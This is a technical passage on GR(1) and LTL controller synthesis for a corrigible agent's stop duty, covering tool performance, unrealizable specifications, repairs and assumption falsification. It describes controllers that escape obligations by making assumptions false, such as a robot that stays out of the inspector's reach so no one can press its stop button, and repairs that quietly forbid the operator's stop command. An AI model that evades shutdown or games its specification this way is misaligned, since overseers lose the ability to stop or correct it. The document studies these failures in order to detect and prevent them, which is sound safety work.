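Bloem and colleagues show that GR(1) synthesis takes on the order of n·m·N² symbolic steps, where n is the number of goals, m the number of infinitely-often assumptions, and N the number of states. Each symbolic step computes Pre once on a whole set of states. The number of steps is polynomial in N, but exponential in the number of Boolean variables, because each new variable doubles N and can multiply the worst case by four.

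In practice, the worst case says little about running times. Maoz and Ringert report the following figures for the two versions of their forklift.

| | Slow version | Continuous version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Boolean variables | 10 | 11 |
| Auxiliary Boolean variables | 13 | 15 |
| Infinitely-often assumptions and goals, after translation | 6 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| Time to decide realizability | 0.2 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
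| Additional time to construct the controller | 1.8 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| States of the controller | 3,412 | 2,888 |

The slow version has 23 variables, so N is 2²³, or about 8.4 million. Taken literally, n·m·N² is then more than 10¹⁵ steps, yet an ordinary laptop decided realizability in a fifth of a second. More than half of the variables are auxiliary, mostly from the automatic translation of specification patterns, and they make the nominal state space 8,192 times larger.

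The stop duty adds very little to this. The command is one Boolean input. The memory variables `latched` and `pending` take one Boolean each, the three-valued `mode` takes two, and a counter for a deadline of 50 steps takes six because it must distinguish 51 values.

The time needed to read the resulting controller is a more serious problem. Maoz and Ringert found that their later controllers were too large to inspect by hand. Loopholes therefore become harder to catch before deployment while the computation is still fast. A designer can still test a large controller automatically, but only for properties they think to write down.

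### The largest specifications that tools solve

GR(1) tools usually store sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD represents a set as a graph of yes-or-no tests on the variables, with identical parts merged. A set of billions of states may need only a small graph, so computing Pre on it can be quick. But the size of the graph depends heavily on the order of the tests, and a bad order can make even a small example unmanageable.

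In *Performance heuristics for GR(1) synthesis and related algorithms* (2019), Firman, Maoz and Ringert compared their tool Spectra with Slugs and RATSY on two standard families of hardware specifications. One family, AMBA, describes an arbiter that shares a chip's bus among several devices called masters. The other, GenBuf, describes a buffer that receives data from many senders. Each tool had four hours per specification.

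| Largest realizable case | Boolean variables | Safety guarantees | Goals | Spectra's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBA, 10 masters | 67 | 236 | 21 | 3,563 seconds |
| GenBuf, 90 senders | 198 | 4,480 | 91 | 98 seconds |

Slugs timed out on AMBA with five or more masters. It finished the largest GenBuf case but took about three times as long as Spectra. Spectra solved GenBuf in a small fraction of the time it needed for AMBA, even though GenBuf has almost three times as many variables, so the number of variables is a poor predictor of difficulty. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for robot supervisors.

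The exponent in the complexity bound isn't a good guide to practical performance either. A direct implementation of the three loops needs on the order of N³ steps, and reusing results from earlier passes reduces this to N². Firman and colleagues measured median savings of only 4 to 8 per cent from this reuse on three sets of realizable specifications.

Tools can often reject an unrealizable specification much faster than they can solve a realizable one. Win only shrinks, so a tool can stop checking as soon as the controller has lost from some initial input. In the stop game with the goal GF work, this happens after one pass, because the operator can press stop at the first step and the state stopped is no longer in Win. Spectra, which uses this shortcut, rejected three unrealizable variants of the ten-master AMBA specification in 17 to 26 seconds each, compared with almost an hour for the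 realizable original. A designer who has forgotten a release clause may therefore find out quickly.

Robot specifications tend to be easier than these hardware examples. Firman and colleagues collected 227 specifications that students had written for eleven Lego robots. The median time to decide realizability was about 30 milliseconds in the earlier of the two classes, and three quarters of the specifications in the later class took less than four seconds. Because students wrote the specifications, not engineers in industry, these figures may not carry over to commercial machines.

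A newer approach avoids building the whole game at once. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel, 2025) starts from a model of separate, interacting components. Its algorithm takes a few components, removes the states from which the controller has already lost, merges states that look the same to the rest of the system, and replaces those components with the smaller result. It repeats this until it can solve what remains as a single game. It produces a set of controllers that run side by side.

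Gagliardi and colleagues used this compositional method to solve problems up to 1,000 times larger than their tool could handle before. In one example, a robot avoids a moving obstacle. The nominal state space is 2¹⁰⁰, but the largest game the algorithm had to solve had 5,180 states. The method did better than the older one in eight of ten problem families. It did worse on air traffic, where it solved 20 of 45 realizable cases and the older method solved 35, because combining loosely connected components produced very large intermediate games. The comparison used a tool that lists states one by one. When the researchers used Spectra to solve the intermediate games instead, the compositional method solved no more cases than Spectra did alone.

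### Full LTL is no longer out of reach

For a requirement that doesn't fit GR(1), a designer can use a tool for full LTL. One such tool, ltlsynt, won the annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, in 2025, solving 1,297 of 1,586 specifications within an hour each.

*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) presents a tool that decides realizability for 1,412 of 1,585 specifications from the same competition, given half an hour for each. It builds the game piece by piece and uses machine learning to guess which piece to explore next. A bad guess slows the search but cannot make the answer wrong. The benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. All four tools in the comparison solved 924 of them in under ten seconds, while 128 remained unsolved. A doubly exponential worst case therefore doesn't rule out LTL for a specification of moderate size, though a designer cannot know in advance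 whether a particular one will be easy.

Language models now do better. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reads the specification and writes a circuit, which a conventional model checker tests against every possible run. If the circuit fails, the model receives a run that breaks the specification and tries again. If the model answers that no controller exists, it has to write a winning strategy for the environment, which the checker also tests. The model solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications on the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of correction.

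An answer from a language model that the checker accepts is as trustworthy as one from a synthesis algorithm, because the guarantee comes from the checker. A GR(1) algorithm that finishes without a controller has proved that none exists, but a language model can run out of attempts even when one does. A model's claim that several duties cannot hold together therefore counts as proof only if it comes with an environment strategy that passes the check.

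### What an open-ended agent would need

All of these specifications begin with a complete list of inputs and outputs. An arbiter's wiring determines its list, but somebody has to decide what belongs on the list for an agent that works on a company's computers.

The stop duty needs an input for the stop command and an output for each kind of action it must halt. The task needs variables for everything in its guarantees, such as which files exist, who has approved a payment and whether an order has arrived. A duty to keep the stop command usable also needs variables for the channel that carries the command from the operator to the agent, and rules for how the agent's actions affect that channel.

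Physical quantities use up variables quickly. Suppose a robot works on a floor 50 metres square, divided into 10-centimetre cells. One position then takes 18 Boolean variables, and the positions of ten people take 180, close to the 198 in the largest GenBuf case. The designer also has to show that the cells represent the real movements well enough for the proof to apply to the real system. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) reviews methods for turning continuous systems into finite models, exactly or approximately, and methods that work on the continuous system directly.

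Faster computers would let the tool handle more variables, but they wouldn't help with things the designer didn't foresee. A finite list has no place for an eleventh person, or for a kind of program that didn't exist when the designer wrote the list. Researchers have begun to relax this limit. In an experiment in *Natural Synthesis*, the model writes one circuit template for any number of clients. No algorithm can solve that problem in general, and the checker tested the templates only for particular numbers of clients. The kinds of input and output are still fixed in advance, and only their number varies.

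Translating requirements into logic is a separate problem, and it is getting easier. *Natural Synthesis* also starts from specifications in ordinary English and gets results comparable to those from formal specifications. But its example of an English specification already names the input signals and the output, so the model has to understand the rule but doesn't have to work out which features of the world the rule should mention.

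This can take a lot of work even for the toy forklift. Maoz and Ringert wrote seven versions of the slow specification. An early one assumed that turning always clears the distance sensor. Synthesis succeeded, and they found nothing wrong when they inspected the controller. But the real robot turned in the corner of a room, faced another wall and stopped. They considered a weaker assumption, that turning eventually clears the sensor, but the robot turned once and then waited for the obstacle to go away. In the version that worked, the environment did not have to clear the sensor whenever the robot stopped or drove forward.

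In another case they could not write the assumption at all. They wanted the robot to leave a station only after picking up cargo, which required assuming that cargo was available at every station. Expressing this in GR(1) might have meant modelling each station's area and the robot's route through it. Instead, they weakened the guarantee to let the robot leave empty.

A failed computation is also easier to notice than a wrong model. If synthesis needs too much computation, the tool runs out of time or memory, and the designer knows that there is no controller yet. If the model is wrong, the tool may still return a controller, with a proof that is valid for the model but may not hold in the real world. More computing power makes failed computations rarer, but it may make modelling errors harder to notice because it allows larger models and controllers, which are harder to inspect.

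The five duties of a corrigible agent require different amounts of modelling and computation. "Stop at once" constrains only the controller's outputs, so a designer can state it without describing the world, provided the list of outputs is complete. A specification with just this duty and no assumptions is tiny, and a tool would solve it almost instantly. Most of the modelling work comes from the task and from the duties about the operator and the stop command, because their formulas have to describe how the agent's actions change things outside it.

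## When no controller can meet the stop duty and the other duties

Even when each duty is easy to meet alone, there may be no controller that meets them all. Our own example is a delivery drone whose controller reads the stop command and the drone's height, from 0 to 10 metres. At each step, the controller either switches the motors off or makes the drone climb, hover or descend. Climbing, hovering or descending changes the height by at most one metre by the next step. The drone starts on the ground and cannot leave it with the motors off. "Airborne" means that the height is above zero.

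```
G (stop → ¬motors)
G (airborne → motors)
GF (height = 10 ∨ stop)
```

The top line is the stop duty, the middle line forbids the drone from falling, and the bottom line is the task with its release clause. The specification is unrealizable because the operator can wait until the drone takes off and then press the button. At that step the motors must be both off and on. If the drone never takes off, the operator never presses the button and the task fails.

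The task is part of this conflict. Without it, a drone that never starts its motors satisfies the other two lines, so a designer who checks only the safety duties would find them compatible.

The unrealizable verdict is useful because ordinary code can hide the same conflict. Suppose a programmer writes one instruction that switches the motors off on a stop command, followed by another that switches them on in the air. The program runs and passes every test on the ground. In flight, the second instruction overrides the first, so the motors keep running after a stop command, even though nobody decided that they should. If the model lets the operator press stop in the air, synthesis exposes the conflict, and somebody has to make that decision before the first flight.

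### Six repairs for the drone

Designers usually repair an unrealizable specification by strengthening its assumptions or weakening its guarantees, as *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) explains. They can also change the machine. Each repair below makes the drone's specification realizable.

| Repair | New or changed formula | What happens if the operator presses stop in flight |
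|---|---|---|
| Assume that nobody does | Assumption: G ¬(stop ∧ airborne) | The specification no longer requires anything |
| Set a deadline for landing | G (n = k → ¬motors), with k at least 10 | The drone lands and cuts its motors within k steps |
| Exempt flight from the stop duty | G ((stop ∧ ¬airborne) → ¬motors) | The drone may stay in the air indefinitely |
| Drop the ban on falling | None | The drone falls |
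| Drop the task | None | The drone may never take off |
| Fit a parachute | G (airborne → (motors ∨ parachute)) | The motors stop at once and the parachute opens |

The top repair makes the specification realizable by assuming that the operator will not act. It leaves the stop duty's formula unchanged, so a reader who checks only the guarantees will miss the problem. If the operator acts anyway, the specification no longer constrains the controller for the rest of the run, and the controller need not cut the motors even after landing.

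Lengthening the deadline k is usually the better repair. A drone at a height of h metres needs h steps to land, and the task takes it to 10 metres, so the specification is realizable exactly when k is at least 10. A designer who insists on k = 3 has to keep the drone at or below three metres and change the task to match.

Unlike "stop at once", the deadline requires an assumption about the weather, because it depends on how fast the drone can descend. If a gust holds the drone up for one step, this safety assumption fails and the stop duty lapses. The designer can allow for gusts by assuming only that the drone descends at least one metre in every two steps, but k must then be at least 20.

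The algorithm can establish that the duties conflict, but not which one to relax, because the right repair depends on facts outside the specification. For example, dropping the ban on falling would be reckless if the drone were over a crowd, but might be right if it were drifting towards a runway.

### Tracing a verdict to its cause

A tool can return a counterstrategy with its verdict, giving the environment's winning plan as a graph. Each state gives values for the variables, and the arrows show how play can continue. Every path through the graph satisfies the assumptions and violates at least one guarantee. In the drone example, the environment only has to leave stop off while the drone is on the ground and press it while the drone is in the air. A designer can play the controller's side against the counterstrategy, try any way of meeting the guarantees, and see why it fails.

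Large counterstrategies are much harder to use, as Maoz and Ringert found with the continuous version of their forklift. In that version, the fork's motor sends the input `liftAck` when it finishes a movement. A memory variable, here shortened to `waiting`, records that a movement is still in progress. They assumed that the motor sends `liftAck` only when the controller is waiting for it.

```
G (X liftAck → waiting)
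```

The specification became unrealizable, and its counterstrategy had 3,735 states. The tool generated a program for exploring the counterstrategy interactively, but the program was too large to compile. An attempt to print the counterstrategy with the reasons for each blocked move ran out of memory. The problem was also hard to shrink by deleting irrelevant parts, because lifting depends on the cargo sensor and the wheels, and the wheels depend on the distance sensor.

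In the end they followed the counterstrategy by hand in a plain text listing. After long stretches of nearly identical states, they reached a station with cargo, lifted it and received an acknowledgement. The environment then acknowledged the same lift again.

| Step | waiting | liftAck | Controller's record of cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement finishes | true | true | not loaded |
| One step later | false | true | loaded |
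| Two steps later | false | false | not loaded |

The assumption compared each acknowledgement with the value of `waiting` one step earlier, when `waiting` was still true. Each acknowledgement reversed the record of whether the fork was loaded, so the second cancelled the first. Maoz and Ringert corrected the assumption by ruling out two acknowledgements in a row.

```
G (X liftAck → (waiting ∧ ¬liftAck))
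```

The forklift's duties were compatible after all. A specification can be unrealizable because its duties really conflict, as with the drone, because a release clause is missing, or because a motor is modeled incorrectly. A designer who deletes guarantees until the tool succeeds may delete a sound stop duty when the fault is elsewhere.

A designer can narrow the search by finding an unrealizable core, which is a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together but that becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. The drone's three guarantees form one core. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) presents QuickCore, an algorithm that finds a core by repeatedly testing smaller sets of guarantees. Adding a guarantee never makes an unrealizable specification realizable, so if part of the specification is already unrealizable, QuickCore can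 discard the rest and continue with that part. It reduces the infinitely-often guarantees before the safety guarantees, because specifications with fewer infinitely-often guarantees are usually faster to check.

A specification often has several cores, and a second algorithm, Punch, looks for all of them. In one example, a lift must visit each of three floors infinitely often but may not go up unless somebody has called it. If nobody presses a button, the lift cannot leave the ground floor. This specification has six cores, and the ban on going up without a call is the only guarantee that appears in all six. A designer who wants to fix the specification by changing only one guarantee therefore has to change that ban.

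Cores also show whether the designer has to remove the stop duty. A repair by deletion must remove at least one guarantee from every core. The stop duty can stay unless it forms a core by itself, because the designer can remove a different guarantee from any larger core. But cores list only guarantees, so a core would not have directly identified the forklift's faulty assumption.

### Repairs that restrict the environment

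Assumption refinement automates the search for missing assumptions. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) starts with an unrealizable specification.

1. Compute a counterstrategy.
2. Generate several candidate assumptions, each of which rules it out.
3. Add each candidate in turn and check whether the specification is now realizable.
4. If it isn't, compute a new counterstrategy and repeat.
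5. Remove any earlier assumption that the newer ones have made redundant.

The last step is their contribution. It matters because superfluous assumptions restrict the environment for no benefit.

Their worked example resembles a stop duty. When the environment sends the signal clear, the controller must then switch off the output valid. The controller must also, infinitely often, grant access while valid is on. No controller can meet both requirements if the environment sends clear forever. The procedure first proposes the assumption GF ¬clear, finds it insufficient, and then generates another that is sufficient by itself.

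```
G (¬valid → X ¬clear)
```

If clear were a stop command and valid meant "running", the assumption would forbid pressing the stop button immediately after any step in which the agent was stopped. Since pressing the button stops the agent, nobody could hold it for two consecutive steps. The agent could also ensure that no stop command came at the next step by pausing. Cavezza and colleagues are repairing a communication protocol, where such a restriction may be reasonable, but the procedure would restrict an operator in the same way.

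They ran their search for 24 hours on each of six specifications, three for the AMBA bus and three for Lego robots. Removing redundant assumptions made the repairs shorter. For a robot that sorts bricks by colour, the most common length fell from five added assumptions to one. The search found no repair for the eight-master bus, although the older method had found ten. A hybrid that also kept the longer candidates found three repairs for that bus, and one of them made all ten older repairs redundant.

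For a self-balancing robot, the older method returned 896 different repairs and the new one returned 483. All of them make the specification realizable, so someone still has to decide which ones describe the real environment. The guarantees stay fixed, so for the drone the procedure could only restrict the operator or the physics of flight. It has no setting that protects the stop command from restriction.

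Asking the operator for approval would expose such a repair. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes a robot that identifies the assumptions its task needs and asks for approval of them in ordinary language. If a drone asked to assume that nobody would stop it in flight, the operator would probably refuse. This safeguard works only if the operator has time to consider each question, and nobody would have time for 896 of them.

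### Repairs after an assumption has failed

Some methods begin later, when a controller is already running and the environment violates an assumption. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* compares two of them on an arbiter that shares a bus between two devices. A user can lock the bus by switching off an input, a, and the arbiter then has a stop duty to grant access to neither device. The original specification also guarantees that every request eventually succeeds. It makes this possible by assuming that a is always on, which means that nobody ever gives the stop command.

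In the test, the user locks the bus at the first step. The simpler method deletes the broken assumption, computes the unrealizable cores and removes as few guarantees as possible. It deletes the stop duty. The resulting controller may grant access while the bus is locked, because its specification no longer contains *a*.

Counting deleted guarantees makes this outcome likely. Without the assumption, the stop duty conflicts separately with the guarantee to each device. Deleting the stop duty resolves both conflicts, while keeping it means deleting two guarantees. With ten devices, keeping it would mean deleting ten. The more of an agent's tasks a stop would interrupt, the more a method that counts formulas favors deleting the stop duty.

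The other method weakens formulas instead of deleting them. It can add a condition or an exception to a rule, or replace "at once" with "eventually". For the arbiter, it keeps all four guarantees and replaces the broken assumption with two weaker ones.

```
GF a
G (a ∨ (¬r1 ∧ ¬r2 ∧ ¬g1 ∧ ¬g2))
```

Here r1 and r2 are the devices' requests, and g1 and g2 are the arbiter's grants. The lower line means that the user may lock the bus only when no device is using it or asking to use it. The wording of the stop duty is unchanged, but the assumption rules out the command whenever it would interrupt something.

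The upper line would have been enough to make the specification realizable. The method includes the lower one because, when two repairs preserve the same guarantees, it selects the one with the stronger assumptions. The stated reason is that one unexpected event is little evidence about what else the environment may do, and that weakening the assumptions too far in the wrong direction may later lead to the loss of a guarantee. This caution is sensible for sensors and traffic, but it is the wrong default for an operator's stop command, because the designer already knows that the operator may issue the command at any time.

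The weakening method examined 831 candidate specifications for the arbiter and 4,571 for a mine pump before selecting one for each. The paper therefore recommends preparing repairs in advance rather than computing them while the machine waits.

*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looks for new actions instead of weakening the guarantees. In one example, a robot carries a cup towards a region where empty cups are forbidden, and the cup unexpectedly becomes empty on the way. The system relaxes the broken assumption just enough to admit this event. It then uses a language model to propose new skills, each described by the states where it starts, passes through and ends. One new skill takes the cup back so that somebody can refill it.

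A GR(1) tool checks whether the specification is realizable with the proposed skills. If it isn't, the system extracts the problem from a counterstrategy and describes it to the language model in a sentence. For example, a counterstrategy state with no way out shows which safety guarantee a new skill would break, and a loop that never reaches some goal shows which task would remain undone. The language model then tries again, up to five times.

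Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations in four workspaces, with three runs each, and 35 of the 36 runs succeeded. Without feedback from counterstrategies, the success rate fell from 97 to 72 per cent. In the smallest workspace, an earlier method based only on formal tools took 144 seconds on average, compared with 92 for the new system. In the three larger ones, it never finished within 3,000 seconds. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the language model ran on faster, heavily optimized hardware. On the other hand, they used o1-preview, a 2024 model that is now well behind the best.

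This approach suits the stop duty because it keeps the guarantees as hard constraints. For the drone, the new skill is the parachute. It helps only if the designer wrote a rule against falling itself. If the rule is G (airborne → motors), the motors must still run whenever the drone is airborne, even with a parachute. The check also covers only the symbolic description of a skill, so a person has to confirm that the robot can perform it.

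### Making the stop duty untouchable

A designer can explicitly protect a duty by using a method that separates hard from soft requirements. In *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the user supplies one hard LTL specification and several soft safety properties. The algorithm looks for a controller that satisfies the hard specification completely and, subject to that, satisfies the soft properties as well as possible. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the search fixes a maximum controller size, turns the problem into satisfying as many weighted logical constraints as possible, and raises the size limit if necessary.

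For the drone, the designer could treat the landing deadline and the ban on falling as hard constraints. A rule against flying over houses could be soft, so the drone would break it if it had no other way to land in time. If "stop at once", the ban on falling and the task were all hard constraints, the algorithm would still report that no controller exists, because they conflict.

As the arbiter shows, the stop duty requires both protecting the formula and keeping the command itself available. The methods differ on both points.

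| Method | The stop duty's formula | The operator's freedom to give the command |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption refinement | Fixed | The method may restrict it |
| Deleting as few guarantees as possible | The method may delete it | Restored, but the command may have no effect |
| Learned weakening | The method may weaken it | The method may restrict it |
| New skills | Fixed | Restored only in the situation just observed |
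| Hard and soft requirements | Fixed if the user marks it as hard | Unchanged |

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* leaves priorities among guarantees to future work, so users of its method cannot yet mark a duty as unchangeable. Such a mark would still not rule out the arbiter's repair, because that repair changes no guarantee.

A simple extra rule would catch it: no assumption may mention the stop command or any memory variable that records it. A designer can enforce this with a text search after every repair. The rule rejects the drone's ban on stopping in flight, the arbiter's restriction on locking, and the assumption GF ¬stop, which rules out permanent shutdown. It also rejects harmless assumptions, such as one about how a hardware latch stores the command.

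The rule doesn't catch assumptions about the controller's own outputs, and the mine pump example shows why such assumptions are dangerous. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. The repair learned after they do includes these three formulas.

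```
assumption:  G (pump → (¬highwater ∨ ¬methane))
guarantee:   G (highwater → X pump)
guarantee:   G (methane → (X ¬pump ∨ X (methane ∧ highwater)))
```

The paper's abstract reports that the repairs in its case studies preserve all the original guarantees, and the text singles out the methane rule as one to keep. Yet the last line adds an exception to that rule. Suppose both dangers appear while the pump is off. At the next step the water rule requires the pump to run, but the methane rule allows this only if both dangers are still present. If either has passed, the controller cannot obey both rules. It can avoid this only by running the pump as soon as the dangers coincide, which makes the assumption false and cancels its remaining obligations. Any controller that wins under this specification must therefore run the pump when an explosion is possible.

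## When the controller wins by making an assumption false

The mine pump's controller wins by causing the event that its specification assumes will never happen. This is assumption falsification, and it can occur whenever the controller's outputs affect whether an assumption holds, because "assumptions imply guarantees" is violated only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares it to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured during the match. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

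They score the four possible outcomes under the implication and again under a ranking for components that are supposed to cooperate. Only the order of the scores matters.

| Outcome | Implication | Cooperative ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees kept | 1 | 1 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees kept | 1 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees broken | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees broken | 1 | 0 |

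In the bottom row, the coach injures a player and loses. The implication counts this outcome as a full success, while the cooperative ranking places it below losing without injuring anyone.

### The forklift that stopped forever

An early version of the slow forklift's specification contained two assumptions about stations.

```
G (stopping → (X station) = station)
G (forwarding → F ¬station)
```

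The upper line means that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the robot stands still. The lower line means that a robot that drives forward will eventually leave the station. The lower line presupposes that the robot keeps driving, although both lines look harmless.

Maoz and Ringert synthesized a controller, ran it, and found that the forklift sometimes stopped and never moved again. At a station, it drove forward for one step, then stopped for good if the sensor still showed the station. Because the forklift stood still, the sensor reading never changed, which made the lower assumption false. The forklift was then no longer required to make deliveries. It still met all its safety guarantees, including the stop duty, which a stationary forklift easily satisfies.

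To find the cause, they had their tool label every transition of the controller with one of three reasons for including it: the transition meets a goal, works towards a goal, or prevents the environment from meeting a liveness assumption. These reasons correspond to the three ways a state can qualify in the GR(1) algorithm. Each label also names the goal or assumption concerned, which let them trace the robot's permanent stop to the assumption about leaving stations.

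This controller had only 80 states, few enough to inspect. Maoz and Ringert repaired the assumption so that driving forward eventually has the promised result unless the robot stops or backs up. Stopping now satisfies the assumption, so the robot must still make its deliveries.

### Why "halt eventually" is still exposed

Strict semantics blocks some of these tricks but not the forklift's, because deliveries are a liveness guarantee. An example from Bloem and colleagues shows which tricks it blocks and which it doesn't. Their example uses requests and grants, but the effect is more striking if the request is a stop command and the grant is a halt.

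```
assumption:  GF stop
assumption:  G (stop → X (¬stop W halt))
guarantee:   G (stop → F halt)
```

W means "until, if ever". The assumptions are that the operator gives the stop command infinitely often but does not repeat it before the agent has halted. The guarantee is that the agent eventually halts after each command.

A controller can satisfy this specification by never halting. After the first command, the operator has to wait for a halt that never comes, so there is no second command. The assumption of infinitely many commands is then false, so the specification doesn't require even the first halt. If the guarantee is instead G (stop → X halt), which is a safety property, strict semantics rules out this strategy.

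### A robot that stays out of reach

In our own example, a robot delivers parts in a warehouse, and an inspector has to check each load before the robot may deliver it. The robot's stop button is on its body, so the inspector can also switch it off during an inspection. The input `check` is true while the inspector is checking the robot. The outputs are `deliver` and `away`, and `away` is true while the robot is somewhere the inspector cannot reach.

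```
assumption:  GF check
assumption:  G (away → X ¬check)
guarantee:   G (deliver → check)
guarantee:   GF deliver
```

The designer needs the assumption GF check because deliveries would be impossible if the inspector never came. One correct controller keeps the robot within reach and makes a delivery at every check. Another correct controller drives the robot out of reach at the first step and keeps it there. The inspector can then no longer check the robot, so GF check is false and the specification requires no deliveries.

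A GR(1) tool may return either controller, because the game remains in the set Stay while the robot waits for a check, whether the robot remains within reach or leaves.

Adding the stop duty G (stop → halt) would not help, because nobody can press the button on a robot that is out of reach. A text search for assumptions that mention the stop command would find nothing, because both assumptions are about checks.

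A more precise assumption could make matters worse. Suppose the designer assumes that the inspector checks the robot at least once every 100 steps, which is a safety assumption. If the robot stays out of reach for 100 steps, the environment has no legal input left, because the inspector has to check the robot and cannot. Once the deadline passes, strict semantics cancels every guarantee, including the stop duty. Hiding then frees the robot from its work, as it does under GF check, and also from having to halt if somebody later reaches the button.

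The standard algorithm sometimes produces a controller that heads for such dead ends. As Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) explain in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, the algorithm counts a position where the environment has no legal move as won, and it can find that position before it finds a route to the goal. The controller gives priority to moves that the algorithm found early, which may be the ones leading to the dead end.

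### Testing with an impossible goal

Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli called a specification well-separated if the controller cannot force its assumptions to fail, and proposed a modified GR(1) game to test for this. *Realizability Is Not Enough* uses a version of the test from later work by Maoz and Ringert. This version keeps the assumptions, removes the initial and safety guarantees, replaces the goals with the single goal GF false, and runs the usual algorithm. No controller can meet that goal, so if the controller wins from any reachable state, it must do so by making an assumption false.

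In this game, all that matters to the inspector is whether the robot is near or away and whether the inspector is checking it. An asterisk marks the states in which the inspector is checking.

```
first    Stay = {near, near*, away, away*}, then {near, away}, then {away}, then no change
so       Near = {away}, then {near, away, away*}, then {near, near*, away, away*}
end      Win  = {near, near*, away, away*}
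```

The tool first removes from the set Stay the two states with a check, because the assumption's condition is true there. It then removes the state near, because the inspector can check a robot that is within reach. The state away remains in Stay, because the inspector cannot come and the robot can choose not to return. The set Near then grows to include every state, because the robot can always drive away. The controller wins the impossible game from every state, so the specification is not well-separated.

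The repair used for the forklift also works here. If the assumption becomes GF (check ∨ away), hiding satisfies it, so a hidden robot must still make deliveries. The assumption's condition is now false only in the state `near`.

```
first    Stay = {near, near*, away, away*}, then {near}, then ∅
end      Win  = ∅
```

The controller can no longer win from any state by making an assumption false, so the amended specification is well-separated. It is still realizable, because a robot can satisfy it by staying within reach.

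The designer could instead leave the assumption unchanged and add the guarantee G ¬away. This closes the loophole because it is a safety guarantee, which the robot must keep even if GF check fails. The specification would still fail the test, because the test ignores guarantees, so a failed test can be a false alarm. The weaker guarantee GF ¬away, that the robot keeps coming back, would not close the loophole because, as with the deliveries, the robot no longer has to meet it after hiding for good.

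### A common fault

Maoz and Ringert (2016) followed up the forklift study in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, where they tested 79 specifications and concluded that the fault is common. As *Realizability Is Not Enough* explains, they classify the fault by whether the controller can force a failure however the environment starts or only from some state that play may reach later, and by the type of assumption that fails (initial, safety or liveness).

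In the inspector example, the controller can make a liveness assumption false from every starting state. In the forklift example, the forklift could get stuck only if the sensor still showed the station after one step forward, so an environment that always moved it off the station at once would have avoided the trap. But nothing on a real floor steers events away from such traps, so the fault matters even when the controller can exploit it only from some states.

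Their tools also compute both a strategy that forces the failure and a core, a minimal set of assumptions that still allows it. Tel Aviv University's user guide to Spectra gives an example with five assumptions about a robot's motor, lift and sensors. The core contains two: that the robot is at a station infinitely often, and that its position relative to the station doesn't change while the motor is off. Any controller can falsify the first by keeping the motor off between stations. When looking for a repair, the designer can ignore the other three assumptions, which are about cargo.

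A sensible-looking repair can also introduce the fault. *Realizability Is Not Enough* describes a simulated delivery robot whose actions may fail. The designers wanted to assume that a robot that keeps trying will eventually succeed. Their first formula was too weak, because the environment could make every move fail and still satisfy the assumption between moves, while the robot was logging the failure. They therefore added a memory variable, `pending`, which becomes true when the robot attempts a move and false only when a move succeeds.

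```
GF (¬pending ∨ X completed)
```

The specification was now realizable, but only because the controller could make the assumption false. After a failed move, the robot could stop trying to move. No move could then succeed, so `pending` stayed true forever and the assumption failed. In one controller, the robot entered a three-state loop in which it repeatedly tried to put an item down and never moved again. The researchers synthesized controllers from this formulation 44 times, using two encodings and 22 variable orderings. All 44 controllers contained a loop from which the robot could never finish its task.

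A separate program, called an auditor in the paper, found these loops by searching the finished controllers. The well-separation test shows whether a controller could win by making an assumption false, while the auditor checks whether a particular controller stops pursuing its goals in one specific way. A coffee machine with the same kind of assumption failed the test, but its controllers passed the audit and worked. The test is fast, taking less than a millisecond for the coffee machine. The pipeline reports a failed test as a warning, but it does not build a robot program from a controller that fails the audit.

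### Synthesizing a controller that doesn't cheat

Repairing each assumption by hand works for small specifications. Ehlers and colleagues object that the necessary exceptions can be numerous and hard to find, which defeats the purpose of automatic synthesis, so they change the algorithm rather than the assumptions.

The main example is a robot that patrols between two places on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle, which may be a person. The specification assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away if it has been next to the robot for a long time. When the obstacle is in a corner, the standard controller often makes the robot drive up to it and trap it there. The obstacle then can't move away, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to patrol. The robot does this from any position that isn't already very close to its goal.

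A cooperative controller must satisfy the specification and, at every point in every run, leave some way for play to continue so that all the assumptions hold. The modified algorithm removes moves that would leave the environment without a legal input. It also requires a path from every winning state to each condition that the environment is supposed to meet infinitely often. The resulting controller alternates between pursuing its own goals and giving the environment a chance to meet the assumptions, so it may corner the obstacle for a while but must eventually let it out.

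| Workspace | Standard synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 8 cells | 0.8 seconds, 83.0 MB | 1.3 seconds, 83.9 MB |
| 32 × 32 cells, with walls and a door | 27.7 seconds, 204.9 MB | 464.1 seconds, 590.3 MB |

The larger problem took about 17 times as long, though the worst-case complexity is still singly exponential in the number of variables. A cooperative controller may also not exist, for instance if the environment can move into a dead end and the controller cannot prevent it. In that case, Ehlers and colleagues suggest using a standard controller and switching to a cooperative one if play reaches a state where one exists.

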